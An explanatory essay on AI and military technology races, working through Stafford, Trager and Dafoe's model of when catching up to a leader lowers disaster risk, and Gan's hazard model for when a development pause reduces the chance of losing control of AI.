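# Why reaching the same capability later can be safer, and when catching up to a technology leader lowers risk

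## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A technology race is a contest between developers, whether companies or states, to be the first to build and use a technology. Some of these technologies can do great harm when they fail, both to their developers and to others. Nuclear weapons are the familiar example, and many researchers now consider advanced artificial intelligence (AI) another. A developer in such a race has to decide how powerful a version of the technology to use and how long to study it before using it.

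*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) argues formally that races between states for a military or political advantage are not always most dangerous when they are close, even though a close race leaves neither side room for caution. The underlying idea can be explained without the formal model. Suppose two developers deploy systems that perform equally well, but one is at the limit of what it knows how to build, while the other knows more and could have built something stronger. The developer that knows more can get the same performance at a lower risk of disaster.

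If that's right, reaching a capability later, with more knowledge, can be safer than reaching it early. It may also mean that a developer that is behind becomes less dangerous once it catches up, because it can then compete without straining. The conclusion about catching up needs much more support than the one about waiting, though it is easy to assume that one follows from the other.

### Capability, knowledge and the trade-off between safety and performance

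Stafford and colleagues define the capability of a version of a technology as the likelihood that using it will achieve the user's goal, which in their model is winning the competition. This is narrower than the usual sense in AI, where a capable model can do many difficult tasks. An ingenious weapon has low capability by their definition if the other side can easily counter it. A "version" includes how people operate the technology as well as its design.

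Stafford and colleagues cite President Eisenhower's decision to authorize American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. The weapons stayed the same, but the commanders were now more likely to be able to stop an invasion even if they lost contact with Washington. As Eisenhower knew, it was also more likely that someone down the chain of command would start a nuclear war by mistake. This is a safety-performance trade-off, in which a more capable version of a technology carries a higher chance of disaster at a given state of knowledge. Their argument requires only that serious trade-offs are common, not that every choice involves one. Some changes plausibly make a weapon both more effective and less accident-prone.

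Knowledge here means what a developer understands about the technology. It determines the most capable version the developer can build and how safely it can build anything less capable. The leader in a race is the developer with more knowledge, and the laggard is the one with less, so a developer can be the leader without having deployed anything. Full implementation means using the most capable version the developer can build, while partial implementation means deliberately using a less capable version that it understands better.

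The argument makes a substantial assumption: that knowledge both raises the maximum capability a developer can reach and helps it make less capable systems safe. Stafford and colleagues suggest that engineers, computer hardware and training data probably work in much the same way. This seems fair for engineers, but hardware is more doubtful. A company that doubles its stock of chips may be able to train a stronger AI system without having learned anything about making the weaker one safe. The argument is strong where whatever raises a developer's maximum capability also teaches it about less capable systems, and much weaker elsewhere.

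### A curve that moves as developers learn

Consider a graph with performance on the horizontal axis and the chance of disaster on the vertical axis. For a developer with a fixed amount of knowledge, the line rises from left to right and stops at the most capable version the developer can build. The risk is highest there because that version is usually the newest, so the developer has had the least time to test it, assess its risks and work out procedures for running it.

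As the developer learns, the line shifts to the right, so that it lies lower at any given performance, and it also extends further than before. The developer can use this shift to get the same performance at less risk (the vertical change) or more performance at the same risk (the horizontal change). The graph doesn't show which a developer will choose. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive version of a closely related model, compares the choice to an investor's option to accept more risk for a higher return.

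In the 2022 model the shift takes an especially simple form. Write K for a developer's level of knowledge and C for the capability level of the version it uses. Below a top level of complete mastery, where the model rules out disasters, the chance that one attempt causes a disaster depends only on the difference K − C. It is δ₀ when the developer goes to its limit (C = K) and a smaller number, δ₁, when it stays one level below. In one of their numerical illustrations Stafford and colleagues set δ₀ at 0.11 and δ₁ at 0.01. The numbers are invented, but they make the claim easy to see:

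| | Uses a version of capability 1 | Uses a version of capability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with knowledge 1 | 11 percent | cannot build it |
| Developer with knowledge 2 | 1 percent | 11 percent |

The left-hand column shows the whole claim. Both developers use a version of capability 1, but the one at its limit runs an 11 percent risk of disaster, while the one with ability to spare runs a 1 percent risk. The gap widens if a developer can try again after a failed attempt. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one disaster is about 69 percent for the developer at its limit and just under 10 percent for the other.

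Stafford and colleagues state that when two developers have equal capability, the more knowledgeable one is using a more sophisticated technology, which happens to achieve the same as the laggard's best. A rough analogy is a modern car driven at the top speed of a very old one.

The right-hand column is more doubtful. It puts the risk at 11 percent again, so working at one's limit is exactly as dangerous for an advanced developer as for a less advanced one. This result follows from the assumption that risk depends only on K − C, which could easily be false. Stronger systems might fail more often at the edge of their makers' understanding, or fail in worse ways, whereas in the model every disaster is equally bad. If so, the comparison within the left-hand column would still hold, but there would be less reason to feel reassured about developers that keep going to their limit.

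### The break-in period

The idea that a capability is most dangerous when it is new predates the 2022 model. Stafford and colleagues quote it from *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a study for RAND, an American research organisation. RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 people, most of them specialists in nuclear security or AI. The participants disagreed about many things, including how AI would unsettle the balance between nuclear powers, but they agreed that the riskiest time would come immediately after AI made something new possible, such as tracking an enemy's missile launchers or advising leaders in a crisis. Geist and Lohn call this the "break-in period". Errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely during this period, and the participants expected them to become rarer with time and further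 technical progress.

Geist and Lohn see two ways the break-in period could end. If a capability arrives in peacetime, its developers can keep working on the system after it could first have been fielded, making it more reliable. Or the system may change little while people learn its limitations and stop relying on it where it is weak. Either way, the chance of disaster falls for the same level of performance. On this view, an AI adviser would eventually make fewer mistakes than the humans it replaced, though it would still make some.

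Sometimes a risk seems to shrink because people learn that it was never there. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans. As Stafford and colleagues recount, his calculations were flawed, yet the physicists went on worrying until the first test in 1945. Learning more about ignition improved the estimate of that risk without changing the risk itself. A decision-maker who can only act on estimates will treat this kind of learning the same as learning that makes a technology safer. But better estimates can also reveal that a technology is worse than anyone supposed, and then they improve safety only if somebody refrains from using it.

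The evidence for the break-in period is an informed guess by a few dozen people about systems that mostly didn't exist yet, and it concerns one sort of danger. Stafford and colleagues consider several sorts of disaster, including weapons that malfunction, weapons that thieves steal and use, and weapons that give a frightened rival a reason to strike first. Practice and testing plausibly make malfunctions rarer, but it's much less clear that they reduce a rival's fear. Geist and Lohn discuss AI that could locate mobile missile launchers, which most nuclear powers rely on for their ability to retaliate. They think a system that nearly works may be especially destabilising, because it creates uncertainty. But a system that worked perfectly would leave the other side's deterrent exposed, and further testing by its owner wouldn't make that less alarming.

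Opponents also learn, and they may tamper with an AI system's training data or feed it misleading inputs to cause the very errors that experience was supposed to remove. Geist and Lohn expected such attacks to remain effective for a long time. So the break-in period may remove errors more fully from a navigation system, whose users all want it to work, than from a military one.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

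Whether a given capability gets safer with time is a question about the technology and what people know of it, with performance held fixed. "Time" here can mean calendar time or time spent learning. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose danger depends on how far the more capable one exceeds a safety threshold. The threshold, which might represent the state of safety research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a steady speed whatever the firms do. If the leading system has capability 10 and the threshold is at 6, rising by half a unit a year, the system is dangerous now, but the identical system carries no risk eight years later. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, arriving later helps only if the laggard has learned something in the meantime, from its own research or somebody else's. Each side has its own knowledge, so a laggard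 that reaches capability 1 at its own limit faces the full 11 percent risk even if the leader mastered that level long before.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, treats safety knowledge as a stock, so whatever researchers learn now keeps protecting later and stronger models. Safety research plausibly reduces danger, but the paper acknowledges that nobody has measured how much danger a month of it removes. Much depends on that amount, and how much researchers need to learn is also an open question.

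Risk also depends on whether the developer stops at that capability. Knowledge that makes the old version safer usually also makes a stronger one possible. In the table, a developer that learns enough to move from the first row to the second can cut its risk from 11 percent to 1 percent, or it can build the stronger version and stay at 11 percent. Modeling Cooperation describe a scenario in which everyone shares a safety breakthrough, but some years later the AI systems on the market are as risky as before because companies have used the whole gain to improve performance. So even when the technology makes lower risk possible, whether a developer chooses it depends on its motives and its rivals.

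Whether a rival's catching up makes the whole race safer is a separate question, because the answer depends on what everyone was doing beforehand. We can see this with the same invented numbers if we assume that each side fields at most one system, that the outcomes are independent, and that the leader fields the 1 percent version while it is ahead. If the laggard was fielding its best system, at 11 percent, the chance of at least one disaster was about 12 percent, and it falls to about 2 percent once the laggard catches up and also fields the 1 percent version. If the laggard was fielding nothing, catching up in the same way raises the chance from 1 percent to about 2 percent. If both sides field the strongest version they can build once they are level, the chance is about 21 percent whatever the laggard did before. The claim about equal performance at unequal risk is true in all of these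 cases. Stafford and colleagues find that catching up can raise or lower the danger, depending mainly on how much the rivals dread each other's victory and how well the laggard's existing technology works.

Since 2025 the argument has mattered in disputes among AI companies and governments, where people are often answering different questions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote as head of the AI company Anthropic that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make their systems reliably do what people intend. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", as The Straits Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Amodei was addressing whether a capability gets safer with time, while Trump was addressing who reaches it first. Someone could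 accept both claims and still not know whether the race would be safer with the rival close behind or far behind.

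## A race model in which the laggard becomes safer by catching up

The effect of catching up depends on what each side was doing beforehand, which *Safety Not Guaranteed* derives rather than assumes. In the model, each side has something to gain, something to fear and a chance of learning more, and Stafford and colleagues work out when it would rather take a risk than wait. The paper is still a working draft, and Fudenberg and Koh, writing in September 2026, cite the November 2022 version.

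### The rules of the race

Two players, which the paper treats as rival states, compete to be the first to use a technology successfully. At the start of each period, both players see each other's knowledge level, which ranges from 1 to 3. Each then chooses a capability level, from 0 (waiting) up to its own knowledge level, without seeing the other's choice. A player with knowledge 1 can only wait or implement at its limit, whereas a player with knowledge 2 can also choose partial implementation at capability 1. If the period ends without a winner or a disaster, each player below knowledge level 3 has a probability α of moving up one level, whatever the other does.

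As before, an attempt causes a disaster with probability δ₀ at the player's limit and δ₁ one level below it. An attempt may also leave the contest undecided, for example because the weapon doesn't work or the other side refuses to be intimidated. This happens with probability σ₁ at capability 1 and a lower probability σ₂ at capability 2. The remaining probability, 1 − σ − δ, is the chance of winning. If the players choose different levels, the one with the stronger version goes first, and the other gets a turn only if the first attempt leaves the contest undecided. If they choose the same level, the order is random.

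Once either player reaches level 3, the level of complete mastery, the race ends in a safe victory, so both players have a reason to be patient.

The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both players −1. The number e measures the enmity between the players and lies between 0 and 1, so each would rather lose than suffer a disaster. The model fits two governments that would both prefer the other's dominance to a nuclear war, however much they dislike each other. It does not cover a government that considers defeat as bad as annihilation, which would presumably take even greater risks than the model allows for.

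Stafford and colleagues then look for equilibria, pairs of plans in which neither player could do better by changing its own plan alone. They consider only plans that depend on the current levels of knowledge, and they assume that both players would act alike in the same position. When several equilibria exist, they report the one with the lowest chance that the race ever ends in disaster. They use "the gap" for the position where one player has knowledge 2 and the other has knowledge 1, and "the tie" for the position where both have knowledge 2.

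### A worked example

The disaster risks of 11 and 1 percent come from the chart of Stafford and colleagues' main result. The chart also uses 0.75 for σ₂ and 0.01 for α. Adding a value of 0.86 for σ₁ completes the example. The percentages below follow from the model's rules but don't appear in the paper. The inputs don't describe any real technology.

| One attempt by | Wins | Causes a disaster | Ends nothing |
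|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard (knowledge 1) at capability 1 | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Better-informed player (knowledge 2) at capability 1 | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Better-informed player (knowledge 2) at capability 2 | 14% | 11% | 75% |

When the players are tied, both use capability 1, since the stronger version would add one percentage point to their chance of winning and ten to their chance of causing a disaster. In each period, the first attempt has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The race continues after that attempt 86 percent of the time, and the second attempt then carries the same 1 percent risk, so the chance of disaster in each period is 0.01 + 0.86 × 0.01 = 0.0186. The race continues after both attempts with probability 0.86² = 0.7396. The tie then persists if neither player has reached level 3, which has probability 0.9801. Over the whole race, the chance of disaster is therefore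 0.0186 ÷ (1 − 0.7396 × 0.9801), or 6.8 percent.

Now suppose one player is behind, with an enmity of 0.9. The laggard uses its only version, at its limit. The leader also uses capability 1, but much more safely. Averaged over who goes first, the chance of disaster per period is 11.16 percent. The race is as likely to continue as before, so dividing by the same number gives a total chance of disaster of 40.6 percent. Including the few races in which the laggard catches up first and a disaster follows raises the total to 40.7 percent.

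With an enmity of 0.5, the laggard prefers to wait, so only the leader makes attempts. Each attempt has a 1 percent chance of disaster, and the overall risk is 6.73 percent. When the players are tied, the risk is still 6.76 percent, because they behave as they did at the higher enmity.

| Enmity | What the laggard does while behind | Overall risk in the gap | Overall risk in the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
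| 0.9 | Uses its best version at once | 40.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | Waits | 6.73% | 6.76% |

So catching up cuts the risk of disaster by about five-sixths in one case and raises it slightly in the other. The increase is small because each careful attempt is thirteen times as likely to win as to cause a disaster, whoever makes it, and a win ends the race. Two careful players therefore run nearly the same total risk as one. The tie is slightly worse only because two players finish the race sooner, which leaves less time for anyone to reach the safe third level.

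The comparison is between two starting positions, so it doesn't show that a laggard left to itself will usually catch up in time. At an enmity of 0.9, fewer than 3 percent of the races that begin with a gap ever become a tie, because learning is slow in this example and the race usually ends within a few periods. To catch up in time, the laggard would have to get its knowledge from somewhere else, or the leader would have to pause and persuade the laggard to wait.

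### When the laggard gambles

A gamble with an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 3 percent chance of victory can be rational for the laggard because it expects to lose anyway. Suppose it were certain to lose if it waited, for a payoff of −e. An attempt ends the race, in disaster or victory, with probability 1 − σ₁, and the laggard then avoids the loss of e. But with probability δ₀ the attempt causes a disaster, and the laggard loses 1 instead. The gamble is therefore worth taking when e(1 − σ₁) is greater than δ₀, which in the example means an enmity above 0.11 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.79. The full calculation, which includes the laggard's small chance of catching up and the leader's small chance of causing a disaster, also puts the threshold near 0.79.

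At an enmity of 0.9, gambling raises the laggard's chance of eventually winning from about 2.5 percent to about 11 percent. The chance of disaster rises from under 7 percent to 41 percent, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 91 percent to 48 percent. The laggard is modestly better off by its own values, while much of the harm falls on the leader.

This reasoning also explains the form of the paper's main result, Proposition 2. Stafford and colleagues call 1 − σ₁ "low-tech performance", although strictly it is the chance that a capability-1 attempt ends the race in either victory or disaster. With the disaster risks held fixed, raising it means raising the chance of victory. The proposition compares the product of enmity and low-tech performance with two thresholds:

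- If e(1 − σ₁) is at most 2δ₁, nobody acts before reaching level 3, and the risk is zero in both the gap and the tie.
- If e(1 − σ₁) lies above 2δ₁ but no higher than a second threshold, τ, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the tie is riskier than the gap.
- If e(1 − σ₁) is above τ, the laggard gambles while it is behind, and the gap is riskier than the tie.

The lower threshold comes from the case where the players are tied. Two patient players with equal knowledge each expect to win half the time, so each has a payoff of about −e/2. Using the partial version ends the race with probability 1 − σ₁ but carries a probability δ₁ of disaster, so a player gains by using it once e(1 − σ₁)/2 exceeds δ₁. In the example, this requires an enmity above about 0.14. The proposition doesn't give a formula for τ, but places it between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ + δ₁, which are 0.02 and 0.15 in the example.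 The value of τ there is about 0.11.

The model multiplies enmity by low-tech performance, so more of one can make up for less of the other, but only to a point. Even a laggard that hates losing won't gamble on a version that can't win, because the gamble could only replace defeat with disaster, which is worse. A laggard with a good chance of success won't gamble either if it can accept the other side's victory. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to beat the United States to a new weapon, whereas Russia might.

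The proposition holds only for certain values of the model's other parameters. Partial implementation has to be quite safe. Full implementation has to be safe enough to tempt a desperate laggard but dangerous enough that tied players hold back from it. (This is also why making full implementation a little safer can backfire.) The proof also requires the rate of learning to be either sufficiently low or sufficiently high. Stafford and colleagues report that, in numerical calculations over a much wider range of values, the tie is still no riskier than the gap when enmity and low-tech performance are both high enough.

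### The hopeless laggard and the nervous leader

The gap is often safest when the laggard has almost no chance of winning. If σ₁ in the example rises from 0.86 to 0.88, each of the laggard's attempts wins 1 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. Even at an enmity of 0.9, the laggard now waits, and the overall risk in the gap falls from 41 percent to about 8 percent. The leader can then proceed with a version it understands well, or hold off, without worrying about what the laggard might do first.

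The danger therefore need not fall steadily as a laggard improves. A laggard that gives up is fairly safe, and so is one that has caught up. A laggard in between is dangerous because it is close enough to win by taking risks but too far behind to win carefully. Stafford and colleagues expect a frustrated but incapable laggard to become more reckless as it starts to catch up. In their main result, "catching up" means reaching or nearly reaching the leader's level of knowledge, and a little progress from far behind may instead increase the danger.

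A reckless laggard also changes the leader's calculation. When the laggard was waiting, the leader had little to fear except its own mistakes. Now each period brings another 11 percent chance that the laggard causes a disaster that hurts them both, and the leader can prevent this only by winning. At an enmity of 0.9, the leader loses only 0.003 by waiting for one period if the laggard is waiting too, on a scale where the shared disaster is a loss of 1. If the laggard is reckless, the leader loses 0.06. Going to the limit also becomes more tempting, because the penalty for doing so over one period, compared with staying one level below, shrinks from 0.09 to 0.03.

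In the example, the leader still narrowly chooses the safer version. Elsewhere in the region where laggards gamble, Stafford and colleagues find equilibria in which the leader uses its strongest version. They compare the leader to a state considering a preventive attack because it expects its situation to worsen otherwise. The laggard's recklessness may therefore lead a cautious leader to abandon its caution, and part of the benefit of the laggard catching up is that it removes this pressure.

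### Versions with different rules

Stafford and colleagues test the result by changing the model in three ways, working partly from numerical examples in their supplementary material.

In one version of the model, a disaster harms only the player that causes it, so the leader has no reason to rush to stop the laggard from causing one. The main pattern still holds, because the fear of losing is enough to make a capable laggard gamble.

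In another version, the third level is no longer perfectly safe. Going to the limit there is as dangerous as at any other level, though more likely to succeed. The original model gives a certain and harmless victory to whoever waits long enough, which no real technology offers. The results are largely similar without this guarantee. Because level 3 is now an ordinary level, the model can also distinguish a large gap from a small one. The large gap is more dangerous than either the small gap or the tie when enmity and low-tech performance are both high, and it is the safest of the three positions when either is low.

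A three-player race is safest with one leader and two laggards when enmity or low-tech performance is relatively low, and with a three-way tie when both are high. Between these cases, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either arrangement. Stafford and colleagues also suspect that extra competitors make a close race more dangerous. Two evenly matched players can each hope to win with a technology that is both safe and effective, but they have less hope of doing so as more players join.

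### How much depends on restraint in a tie

The fall from 41 percent to 7 percent in the worked example has two parts. The laggard stops using a version at the edge of its understanding, and it doesn't start using a stronger version at the edge of its new understanding. The second part is easy to overlook, and it depends heavily on the numbers in the example.

In the example, the stronger version has little advantage, winning 14 percent of the time against 13 for the weaker one. Suppose instead that σ₂ is 0.50, so that the stronger version wins 39 percent of the time, still with an 11 percent chance of disaster. At an enmity of 0.9, players in a tie now go to their limit. Catching up still lowers the overall risk, from about 29 percent in the gap to 22 percent in the tie, but this is a much smaller reduction than in the example.

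The model also assumes that knowledge both prevents disasters and makes winning more likely. The laggard and the better-informed player at capability 1 are supposed to be using equally capable versions, yet the better-informed player wins 13 percent of the time and the laggard 3 percent. This happens because σ₁, the chance that an attempt ends in neither victory nor disaster, is the same for both, so every disaster that knowledge prevents becomes a victory. That's reasonable if the attempts that end in disaster would otherwise have worked, but less so if most of them would otherwise have come to nothing. Suppose the better-informed player wins only 3 percent of the time at capability 1, with its chance of disaster still at 1 percent and the other original numbers unchanged. Careful play is then so slow that players in a tie abandon it at an enmity of 0.9, and the overall risk is about 53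 percent in the gap and 43 percent in the tie. In both variations, the gap is still riskier than the tie, but by much less than in the original model.

Restraint may also depend on what each player expects of the other. Stafford and colleagues choose to study the best case, in which players settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, but they acknowledge that real rivals may fail to do so. They find that the best and worst equilibria differ most when the temptation to sacrifice safety is moderate. In that range, each player holds back if and only if it expects the other to.

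The worked example has this problem at a very high enmity of 0.99, where the tie has two equilibria. If both players expect restraint, both use the weaker version and the overall risk is 7 percent. If each expects the other to go to its limit, both do, because a player that held back would always go second and would probably lose, and the risk is 43 percent. In the gap, the risk is about 41 or 42 percent whichever they expect. So when each player expects the other to go to its limit, catching up makes the race very slightly more dangerous, with the technology and payoffs unchanged.

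Later models suggest that this result doesn't depend on one set of numbers. Fudenberg and Koh study a race between two firms in which racing at full speed and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria when the risk is moderate. In one example, the leader starts exactly at the safety threshold. If its rival will race regardless, the leader races from the start, because that is worth 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3396 for slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing again. If the rival would also slow down once the two were level, the leader would let it catch up. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the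 other will give way first.

A tie seems to make restraint possible. Whether the players achieve it depends on how much they trust each other and how well each can see what the other is doing. Catching up is supposed to help when enmity is high, but high enmity is likely to damage both trust and visibility.

### Winning from behind, and the pace of progress

The laggard gambles because it can win without overtaking the leader. In the model, the laggard's chance of success on a given attempt doesn't depend on how much the leader knows, and the laggard gets that attempt unless the leader has already ended the race. Stafford and colleagues call their assumptions about how the race ends crucial.

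An older and better-known model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), makes the opposite assumption. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a race in which the firm with the highest score always wins and only the winner can cause a disaster. Firms cut safety to raise their scores, and their rivals respond by doing the same. A firm too far behind to win gains nothing by cutting safety, so a reckless laggard is dangerous only if it can take the lead. The pressure to cut safety comes from rivals close enough to overtake each other.

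Which assumption fits better depends on the prize. A state with an inferior weapon may still get its way if its rival's superior one is still in the laboratory, so winning from behind is plausible for military technologies that nobody has fielded yet. It is less plausible in a market where customers simply buy the best product. Stafford and colleagues also mention a race that ends when the laggard falls so far behind that it gives up. They expect effort and corner-cutting in such a race to peak around the point where the laggard is about to drop out, because a little extra effort makes the most difference then.

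In the model, a victory also ends the danger for good, so two careful players are hardly riskier than one. If the winner kept operating its system for years and the loser eventually deployed one too, each additional developer would add its own risk, and a laggard that waited would improve everyone's safety more than the example suggests.

Progress in the model costs nothing and occurs at a fixed rate. Stafford and colleagues made this assumption to focus on deployment decisions. They concede that if research became expensive enough, a state might deploy a risky technology just to end the race, but they expect this to be rare because states would usually turn to other sources of power first.

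Companies choose their own pace. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose its speed at every moment. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) have firms divide their resources between speed and safety. In their model, more resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner, but can make catastrophe more or less likely, depending on the size of the market. On this view, a laggard that received help could spend it on going faster. This section's race model rules that out by fixing α. It can therefore show that a laggard with more knowledge would behave better in a given race, but not what the laggard would do with the engineers and money that produced the knowledge.

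### Copying a capability without the knowledge

All of this assumes that a laggard gains the leader's understanding as well as its capability when it catches up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where safety advances on its own, the laggard learns nothing about safety by catching up, and a system of a given capability is equally dangerous whichever firm has it.

Theft can also transfer a capability without the knowledge of how to use it safely. Stafford and colleagues cite Allen and Chan's observation that someone who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon itself, without having to build it as they would from stolen plans for a physical weapon. But the thief may not get the owner's test results, operating procedures or experience of what went wrong.

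Suppose the laggard in the worked example still has knowledge 1 but has copied the capability-2 version. The model doesn't give the odds for a player using a version beyond its own understanding, so assume, generously, that the copy is no more dangerous in the laggard's hands than in the leader's. Each attempt then wins 14 percent of the time and causes a disaster 11 percent of the time. Copying has improved the laggard's chance of winning but has not given it a safe way to use the new capability.

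Copying raises the risk most when the laggard would otherwise have waited. An attempt with the copied version ends the race 25 percent of the time instead of 14 percent, so gambling becomes worthwhile at an enmity of just over 0.4 rather than 0.79. At an enmity of 0.5, copying raises the overall risk from 7 percent to about 32 percent. If the laggard had acquired the leader's knowledge instead, the risk would have stayed at 7 percent.

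At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard was already gambling. Copying lowers the risk from 41 percent to 32 percent because the better version is more likely to win before anything goes wrong. Even this gain depends on the generous assumption, since copying would make the race more dangerous at high enmity too if each attempt with the copied version had more than about a 14 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the laggard had the leader's knowledge, the risk would have fallen to 7 percent.

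Tests of copied AI systems can help show how closely real copying resembles either case. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a companion model of a bargain in which a leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The leader has already tested the technology it shares, so the laggard can avoid repeating the leader's mistakes. A laggard that copies only the finished system may have to make those mistakes itself, with a more powerful version than it could have built alone.

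## When more time lowers the risk of reaching a given capability

In the race model of Stafford and colleagues, a player that waits does no harm, because nothing it owns can cause a disaster until it makes an attempt. AI companies, however, keep running their existing systems, which can do damage while researchers work out how to make the next one safe. Delay therefore lowers risk by letting the developer reach each capability with more safety knowledge, but raises it by exposing everyone to existing systems for longer.

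### The danger of standing still and the danger of moving

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. As *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains, a state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as exposure to asteroid strikes, and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from a single event, such as creating the first superintelligent AI, and waiting doesn't add to it.

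In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) show that if each level of technology carries its own hazard, faster progress lowers the total danger because civilisation spends less time at each level (unless a catastrophe is certain anyway). They call the danger of the steps between levels transition risk. If each new experiment is equally dangerous whenever someone runs it, speed doesn't change this risk, just as playing rounds of Russian roulette closer together doesn't change the chance of surviving them all. Under these assumptions, going slower helps only if it means avoiding some steps altogether. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

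But Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example where faster progress is disastrous. Suppose the hazard is the level of technology divided by the square of elapsed time, because safety policies and tools keep improving at their own pace. The total danger is finite if technology grows less than in proportion to time, so civilisation may survive, but infinite if it grows more than in proportion, which makes a catastrophe certain. So going slower can help when protection improves with time and faster technological progress doesn't speed up that improvement equally.

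### A hazard law with safety knowledge in it

The economist Li Gan uses a model with this feature in several papers on AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows development from a system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The catastrophe is a loss of control over AI. Its hazard at any moment, meaning the chance per month that it happens now if it hasn't happened yet, is

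hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a system of the current capability in use. The step hazard, k, is the danger per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the speed of progress, v, gives a monthly figure. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. During a pause v is zero, so only the state term remains, and it shrinks as long as researchers keep adding to S.

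Gan's state hazard is narrower than Bostrom's state risk because it covers only the danger from the AI systems themselves. It excludes asteroids, engineered diseases and other dangers humanity faces while it waits.

The law also assumes that knowledge reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion. In the main version of the model, safety knowledge never goes out of date, and it grows at a steady rate when a developer spends a constant share of its computing power on safety. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest has diminishing returns, so raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 100 percent makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. These assumptions make it hard to substitute money for time, which is much of the reason delay is valuable in the model.

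A developer can still lower the risk somewhat without delaying capability. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while capability advances on its original schedule. In one case this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, while customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise have received during the period.

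### Where the numbers come from

In Gan's main scenario, safety knowledge grows by 0.086 a month. A month of research therefore removes about 8.3 percent of all later hazard, and a year cuts that hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

Gan based this learning rate on a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, not on a measurement. In the group's worked example, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The group judged that a system of independent risk assessments and government limits could reduce that chance to about 40 percent. Gan assumed that such a system would act like a year's pause at the start, then chose the learning rate that makes the pause produce the 40 percent. The model therefore can't be evidence that a year's pause would help that much, because Gan assumed that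 benefit when choosing the rate.

The other inputs are also judgments made for the scenario, including an even split between state and step hazard and the assumption that three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability range. Gan describes the numbers as illustrative. Many people put the overall danger far below 75 percent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

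### The value of a month, and when it is negative

Hazards add up over time. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. Gan calls the hazard avoided by delaying one more month the "value of a month".

At full speed, developers in the scenario put half their computing power into capability research. Cutting this share to a quarter lengthens development from 18 months to about 22 and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 66 percent. For a very small slowdown from full speed, the value of a month is 0.083. Arriving with more knowledge adds about 0.108 to this value, and the longer exposure subtracts about 0.026.

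An extra month of development increases risk if nobody learns anything during it, because it only adds exposure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power and lengthens development from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

More time can also raise the risk even when learning continues. Suppose all systems are equally dangerous, whatever their capability, and advancing adds no danger of its own. A slow developer and a fast one then face the same hazard on any given date, because they have been learning for the same time. The slow developer takes months longer to reach the given capability, so it is exposed to the hazard for longer and its total risk is higher. It knows more when it reaches each capability, but this doesn't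 help because more capable systems are no more dangerous in this example.

Each month at a given capability would also be riskier if the same 75 percent danger came within 9 months instead of 18. The exposure risk added by a month's delay would rise to 0.064, while the benefit from knowledge would hardly change, leaving a net value of about 0.046. Very fast progress therefore leaves less time but doesn't make each extra month more valuable.

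### A simple test for a pause

We can turn this into a test for whether a developer should pause. The illustration below is based on a more general result in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Suppose the developer stops advancing for d months, then follows its original path unchanged. Let h now be the monthly state hazard of its present system, after allowing for what researchers already know, and let A be the total hazard still ahead on that path. Safety knowledge grows by σ a month.

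The hazard during the pause starts at h and falls as researchers learn, so the pause adds h(1 − e^(−σd))/σ in total. When development resumes, every later hazard is lower by the factor e^(−σd), which saves A(1 − e^(−σd)). The bracketed term appears in both expressions and cancels. The pause lowers the overall risk only if

A > h/σ

With σ at 0.086, the danger still ahead has to exceed about 11.6 months of hazard at the present level.

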